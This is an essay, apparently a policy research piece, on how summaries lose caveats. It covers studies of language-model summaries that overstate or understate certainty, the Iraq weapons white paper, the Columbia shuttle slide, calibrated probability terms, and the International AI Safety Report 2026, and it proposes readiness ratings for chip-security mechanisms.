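Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), enough to turn 50 broad summaries in 100 into about 66. DeepSeek changed most, from 26 to 67 in the table, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but say this explanation is untested. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't mention scope. "Enoxaparin is more effective" isn't inaccurate in the everyday sense, so a model could follow the instruction and still broaden the claim.

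Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, had a larger effect. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 50 in 100 summaries were broad at 0.7, about 19 would be at 0. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting. But Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at temperature 0, altered the certainty of claims more often. They measured how certain claims sound, not how widely they apply, so the two results may be compatible. Together they don't support advising a ministry to set the temperature to 0.

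### The same shifts in a sentence about chips

Suppose engineers had written, "In our trial, 40 of 50 modified chips stopped working when their operating licences expired." This sentence and the versions of it in the table are illustrations. No such trial took place, and no language model wrote the versions.

| Shift | New sentence | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified to unquantified | "In our trial, modified chips stopped working when their operating licences expired." | Ten chips kept running |
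| Past to present tense | "Four in five modified chips stop working when their operating licences expire." | The figure comes from one trial |
| Description to recommendation | "Regulators should require operating licences, because 40 of 50 modified chips stopped working when theirs expired." | The engineers gave no such advice |

The first version leaves out the fact most useful to a regulator, since smugglers would want to know why ten chips kept running. With all three shifts, the sentence becomes "Operating licences stop chips, so regulators should require them."

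But the coding doesn't detect dropped conditions, which are the loss that matters most in this field. For example, a summary might shorten "An operating licence stops a smuggled chip if engineers have hardened the chip" to "An operating licence stops a smuggled chip". The coders would record no change, because both versions are unquantified and in the present tense, and so count as broad. A model could remove every such condition from a report on chip security without the test recording any change.

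The present tense is sometimes correct. For example, "The H100 contains a trusted execution environment" is better than the same sentence with "contained". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified. Peters and colleagues later found that lay readers take unquantified ones to apply more widely, so the harm depends on whether the evidence supports that wider reading.

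### Newer models and changes in certainty

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the texts were scientific and medical. No published study seems to have repeated the three-shift coding on models from 2026. In the closest study, Belem and colleagues gave models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, asked for rewrites, and had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. The judge's ratings agreed with the average of 129 human raters more closely than a typical rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

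Models changed certainty most when Belem's team asked them to rewrite a scientific finding as if for *The New York Times*. The table gives the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. The middle column is the total number of changes minus the rises.

| Model | Certainty rose | Certainty fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 53.9% |
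| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 30.5% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that models generally tend to raise certainty. Most models they tested did, but on this task GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. A briefing by GPT-5.4 might therefore make a mechanism look less ready than the engineers think it is.

By the same measure, journalists' stories about the findings changed the level of certainty in only 24% of cases. The journalists had other information and other aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Human raters in Wührl's study also found changes in 60% of human-written reports, which suggests that the absolute figures depend heavily on the method.

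The team also tested smaller models on whole documents, with tasks that included summarising. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human raters. It scores only claims that appear in both texts, so it doesn't count caveats that disappear completely.

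A finding may also pass through several chatbots, as when an aide uses one to condense a briefing that another chatbot condensed from the report. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, 20% of the sentences were more certain than the originals after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

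### Prompts that name the hedge

Specific instructions work better than a general request for accuracy. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, the three instructions cut changes in news-style rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, though an individual summary can still overstate or understate the certainty of its source.

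Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found similar limits with hospital notes. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" may want another scan, while a diagnosis of "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment. Du and colleagues marked 9,184 such statements in 1,200 documents and had three models summarise the notes for the next clinician.

With a plain request, the models mentioned only 50% to 55% of the medical conditions. For the conditions they mentioned, they kept the stated level of certainty in 43% to 46% of cases and made a flat assertion in about 40%. When instructed to preserve uncertain statements, they kept the right level in 56% to 63% of cases and also mentioned more of the conditions. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all marked statements that appeared in the summaries with the right level of certainty, which was less than a quarter with the plain request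 and at most 42% with the instruction.

Those figures cover more than hedges, since about a third of the marked statements were firm denials such as "no evidence of". The labels were also automatic, and human reviewers found 82% of a sample correct. Even so, the failure is large and mostly in one direction.

Models seem able to recognise a hedge, even if they have difficulty keeping it in a summary. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one statement at a time and asked how certain it was, the model chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. This suggests that it might help to ask a model to check a finished summary against the original as a separate step.

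*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions that would suit such a check. One is whether the summary presents a tentative or conditional claim as certain, and another is whether it presents a speculative idea as established fact. The first would catch the deleted "if" that the three-shift coding misses.

### Summaries of policy reports

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science, and no published test appears to score how well models keep the hedges in policy or AI governance reports. The closest is *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models on 18 tasks, including writing policy briefs from scientific papers, and compared the results with 85 briefs by the papers' own authors. In examples that experts reviewed, models left out methods and key numbers, invented causal claims and gave vague recommendations.

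Wu and colleagues include identifying caveats among the skills a brief writer needs. But they ask models to sort sentences by their use in a brief into five categories: the policy problem, the findings, the methods, the policy implications and "none". A sentence such as "this holds only if inspectors can visit the chips" does not clearly fit any of them. A brief could therefore score well on the benchmark by covering the first four categories, even if it omits every such condition.

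Other studies are more favourable to the models. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* describes a small exploratory comparison in which models made errors about as often as human annotators but more often assessed the quality of the study, which is a caveat about the strength of its evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the usual reasons for thinking that models have solved summarising: people prefer their summaries, other models do too, and the summaries contain fewer invented facts than human ones. A summary could meet all three criteria and still omit the main condition on a finding.

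Researchers also disagree about which omissions matter. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that weaken or correct a claim they were only asked to summarise, and its labelling guide treats leaving out the methodology as harmless. That is sensible for the study's purpose, but it would be a poor rule for summaries of METR's time horizons, because the 50% success rate is both part of the method and the caveat that most retellings omitted.

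Spoken caveats may be more likely to be lost than written ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about health mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones largely survived. If the same is true in English, a summary of a hearing would be more likely to keep a witness's caveat if the witness said that the mechanism "may not work" than if they said "I'm not really sure it'd work".

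Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI tools for reading research should report how much a summary left out and how easily a reader could recover it. Ease of recovery would be more useful to an aide, because any one-page summary of a hundred-page report leaves out nearly everything. A link from each claim to the page that states its conditions would be even more useful, but only to readers who followed it.

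## Official inquiries into missing caveats and the formats that followed

Comparing a report with its summary can show that a caveat is missing, but rarely who removed it or why. Official investigators can learn more, because they can obtain drafts and recordings and question the people involved. Two American inquiries had this access, one into intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war and the other into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

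### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

On 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence released an unclassified white paper, which also served as the public version Congress had requested. Congress authorised the use of force the following week. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons.

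The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the classified 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs line by line with the unclassified white paper. Their key judgements were almost identical in layout and substance, but the white paper left out many of the caveats.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
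|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all its key aspects are active | All its key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Department of Energy thinks probably not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; some think probably not |
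| Drone | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think it is probably for biological weapons |
| Attack on the United States | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The last row matters most because the missing "if" changes the argument about the war. According to the estimate, an attack that threatened the regime was the main reason Iraq might strike the United States. Someone who read only the white paper's key judgements would see Iraq as a threat whether or not the United States invaded.

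The missing names also matter because, in both cases, the agency that disagreed was the one that knew the subject best. The Department of Energy had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for analysing drones. "Most" was also a weak summary of the dispute over the tubes, even in the classified version. That majority included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from all sources, while the four agencies that do were split two against two.

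The white paper moved one hedge instead of removing it. The estimate assessed that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas, sarin and two other agents. The white paper stated the renewed production as a fact and put "probably" before the list of agents, so the doubt applied only to which chemicals Iraq was making.

### Why the writers removed the caveats

The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the committee's staff that he had asked the writers to avoid "we" for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, and without one nobody would know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was a judgement.

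This may well be true, but it does not explain why nobody replaced the phrase. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The committee asked for other white papers to check what was normal, but the agencies did not provide them.

The officials had a better reason for leaving out the names of the agencies that disagreed. They feared that if Iraq learned which innocent explanation for the tubes some American experts believed, it could use it as a cover story. That reason does not apply to the chemical stockpile. The white paper could have stated that there was little specific information about the stockpile without helping Iraq much.

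Some caveats had already disappeared inside the classified estimate. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, although such estimates normally take months. A State Department analyst told the committee that more time would have let the key judgements "better reflect what was in the back of the book", and was worried because many readers read only the key judgements. One key judgement states without qualification that Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst said that adding "we assess", as in the body of the text, would have made it more accurate. The white paper repeated the judgement without that qualifier.

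Later papers also dropped caveats. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the documents that omitted this dissent included a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration.

### What the committee could not establish

The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It had much less evidence about the decision to go to war than about the text, because the White House refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefs. Without them, the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had learned. It also postponed the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, complained that the report told "less than half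 the story".

The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Its members disagreed about political pressure more generally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, Democrats on the committee wrote a dissent accusing the administration of politicising the analysis.

Restoring every caveat would not have made the estimate right. The committee judged that most of the estimate's major conclusions either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. A senator who read "we judge" in every sentence would have been less certain, but still could not have seen how thin the evidence was.

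### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage and briefed officials while the shuttle was in orbit. It broke up on its return two weeks after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints one of the engineers' slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information.

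According to the slide's title, test data indicate "conservatism", which suggests that the engineers' computer model erred on the safe side. In tests, the model had indeed predicted more damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than occurred. But the last two lines describe the flight as "significantly outside" the test data and give the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the test piece. Readers had to divide the two to learn that the foam was 640 times larger, a figure investigators later reduced to 400. A model that overestimates the damage from small fragments may not do so for a piece hundreds of times their size.

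On the scale of stated, implied and absent, this caveat counts as stated. The Board nevertheless found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and not realise that it described a threat to life. The scale therefore overrates a document that puts its main condition in the last line, under a title that suggests the opposite. The slide's vocabulary made the danger even harder to recognise, because it uses "significant" or "significantly" five times with meanings that, by Tufte's reading, range from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board.

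The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts to fit the schedule. It then became a three-minute item at the meeting of the managers in charge of the mission. Those managers never received the e-mails in which other engineers described their worries.

The Board could not show that a better slide would have saved the crew. Tapes of the meetings showed the managers' leader rushing towards a conclusion she had already reached, that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Managers had also turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, so the engineers had to prove a danger without the evidence they needed. The Board found that NASA's culture and structure contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. But it saw the slides as part of that culture, and was surprised when NASA officials kept giving it similar ones instead of technical reports.

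### Fixed words for likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies had been looking for a better way to express doubt since at least 1976, when the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its publications. In 2004, after the Iraq estimate, Congress required regular checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued rules in 2007 and replaced them with its *Analytic Standards* (2015).

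The standards separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst might also give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election in a country without opinion polls, but with low confidence. Under the standards, analysts should not put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

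The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar system. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they also choose a likelihood term from a fixed list.

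| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An 85% chance is "very likely" in American intelligence reports but only "likely" in IPCC reports, so an official who reads both has to remember which scale applies. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas the American ranges meet only at their edges. The American standards are weaker on confidence, because they do not define high, moderate or low confidence and agencies use the terms inconsistently.

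The IPCC's summaries for policymakers print the confidence or likelihood term in italics next to the claim, often in brackets, followed by the numbers of the sections that contain the evidence. This format suits short documents because someone who shortens the summary again has to delete the term on purpose, and a reader who doubts a claim knows which sections to check.

### Whether readers understand the words

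Readers often don't interpret the words as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with people reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. In an earlier experiment, Budescu and two colleagues found large errors even among people who had the IPCC's definitions in front of them.

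Some of this pull towards the middle may arise because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. Someone who misjudges a 95% statement can be at most five points too high but up to 95 points too low, so even random mistakes would lower the average. Whatever the cause, if engineers write that an operating licence is very unlikely to stop a hostile state, policymakers will probably think the licence has a better chance of working than the engineers do.

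Budescu, Por and colleagues found that people's interpretations of probability words came closer to the intended range when the text gave both the word and the figures. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 people. With the range in brackets after the term, answers matched the standard 66% of the time, compared with 32% without any guide. Neither a table that readers could open with a click nor a pop-up made much difference. A definition at the back of a report is therefore a poor substitute for giving the range in the sentence.

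These experiments tested members of the public, not legislators or their aides, and measured what people understood at the time, not what they later passed on. Still, giving a numerical range appears to reduce trust only slightly, which removes one reason for leaving the figures out.

Calibrated words also express only likelihood. Even when "likely" has a defined range, "location verification is likely to work" has no clear meaning until somebody defines "work". An author would have to write something like "likely (55–80%) to detect a chip that its owner has moved to China, if the owner has not extracted the signing key". That wording specifies the adversary and the dependency, but the strength of the evidence still needs a separate statement of confidence.

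### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart in AI to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It is meant to inform policymakers without recommending policies.

The report has adopted some ways of showing uncertainty. Its risk sections have headings for evidence gaps, and the chapter on capabilities includes forecasts and four scenarios for 2030. A table on cyberattacks separates trends to which AI has "very likely" contributed from those to which it has "likely" contributed, and gives reasons. But neither the introductory pages nor the executive summary defines these terms, so the summary's statement that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" could mean a probability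 of 55% or 95%. A list of key developments mentions coding tasks that AI agents can "reliably complete" without giving a success rate, the same omission that distorted METR's time horizons. The executive summary also has no section references beside its claims.

A result from an AI hacking contest shows how shortening a text affected a caveat. In the contest, run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, AI systems searched real software for security flaws that the organisers had planted. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported the original result, in which the finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws, or 77%. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the share to 86%.

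| Version | Who found the flaws | Which flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Seven teams' systems together | Planted | 77%, later corrected to 86% |
| AI Safety Report, body | "One AI system" | Planted, plus some others | 77% |
| AI Safety Report, key points of the same section | "An AI agent" | Those "in real software" | 77%, and a place in the top 5% of over 400 teams |
| AI Safety Report, executive summary | "An AI agent" | Those "present in real software" | 77% |

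The executive summary omits that the organisers had planted the flaws, and the percentage makes no sense without that fact. DARPA could calculate the share of flaws found only because it had planted and counted them. Nobody can calculate that share for real software, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws it contains. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence of usefulness outside a contest but can't be expressed as a percentage for the same reason.

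An earlier mistake is harder to spot. The body of the full report also credits a single system with the combined result of all seven, so checking the executive summary against it would not reveal the error. DARPA's announcement does not give the best team's share of that result. The key points then add a ranking that cannot come from the same final, which had only seven teams, all using AI. The ranking probably comes from another contest.

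A day after publication, Fattahi's (2026) summary for a research institute, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listed "AI agents reaching the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions" among the critical findings. This turned a finding about one agent in one competition into a claim about several agents in several competitions.

The report's main finding on biological weapons kept its caveat in the executive summary. In the body, Bengio and colleagues write that developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models could "meaningfully assist novices" in creating such weapons. The summary drops "meaningfully" but still says that developers could not rule out this possibility. It adds that it is still difficult to tell how much practical barriers, such as obtaining materials, hold people back.

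The grammar of the two findings may explain the difference. An editor can delete "introduced by the competition organisers" and still have a complete sentence, just as the Iraq white paper's writers could delete "we judge that". In the biological finding, the words about helping novices depend on "could not exclude", so an editor who deletes that phrase has to rewrite the claim. This is a guess based on a few sentences, but it would be easy to test on a larger set.

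News coverage also simplified the report's judgement of existing safeguards. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls current safety practices "insufficient". The report's executive summary describes technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited, and recommends using several at once. The headline fairly reflects the limits, but a minister who read only the headline would not learn that the safeguards were improving.

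Even a faithful summary of the report would now need to include its date. It stated in February that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

### A readiness rating beside each mechanism

Likelihood terms suit findings about what is true or what will happen, but a readiness rating would be more direct for a mechanism that nobody has finished building. A briefing could print one of Ansari's four levels after each mechanism's name, as the IPCC prints its level of confidence. The rating would also have to name the adversary, for example "remote attestation (cooperative owner: near-term; hostile state: requires R&D)". This takes less than a line and prevents the most common confusion about the technology.

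Readers could misread such a label, for example by taking level 7 on the engineers' nine-point scale to mean that a technology is 78% finished or has a 78% chance of working. The step from 6 to 7 may take longer than all the earlier ones. Nobody seems to have tested how legislators interpret these ratings, though Wintle's experiment would be easy to adapt.

A wrong label can do more harm than no label. NASA engineers devised the original readiness scale in the 1970s, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed NASA's habit of describing the shuttle as "operational rather than developmental" among the causes of the accident. Managers who think of a vehicle as operational expect routine flights and are less likely to treat each piece of loose foam as a test result. A chipmaker that wants a mandate or a think tank that wants funding would have similar reasons to choose a flattering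 rating, so someone without a stake in the outcome should assign it.

The more basic objection is that a press officer can delete a bracketed rating as easily as the white paper dropped "we judge". Writers can make this harder by putting the rating into the sentence. "Engineers have designed an operating licence but have not built one that resists tampering" leaves an editor little to remove without rewriting the claim.

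Congress could go further and make a decision depend on the rating. A 2006 law generally stopped major weapons programmes from entering full development until a senior official had certified that the technology worked in a relevant environment, roughly level 6 on the scale. A chip bill could similarly provide that a requirement for operating licences takes effect only after independent testers, given the resources of a specified kind of attacker, have failed to defeat the licences. The condition would bind the Commerce Department even if press releases about the bill omitted it.
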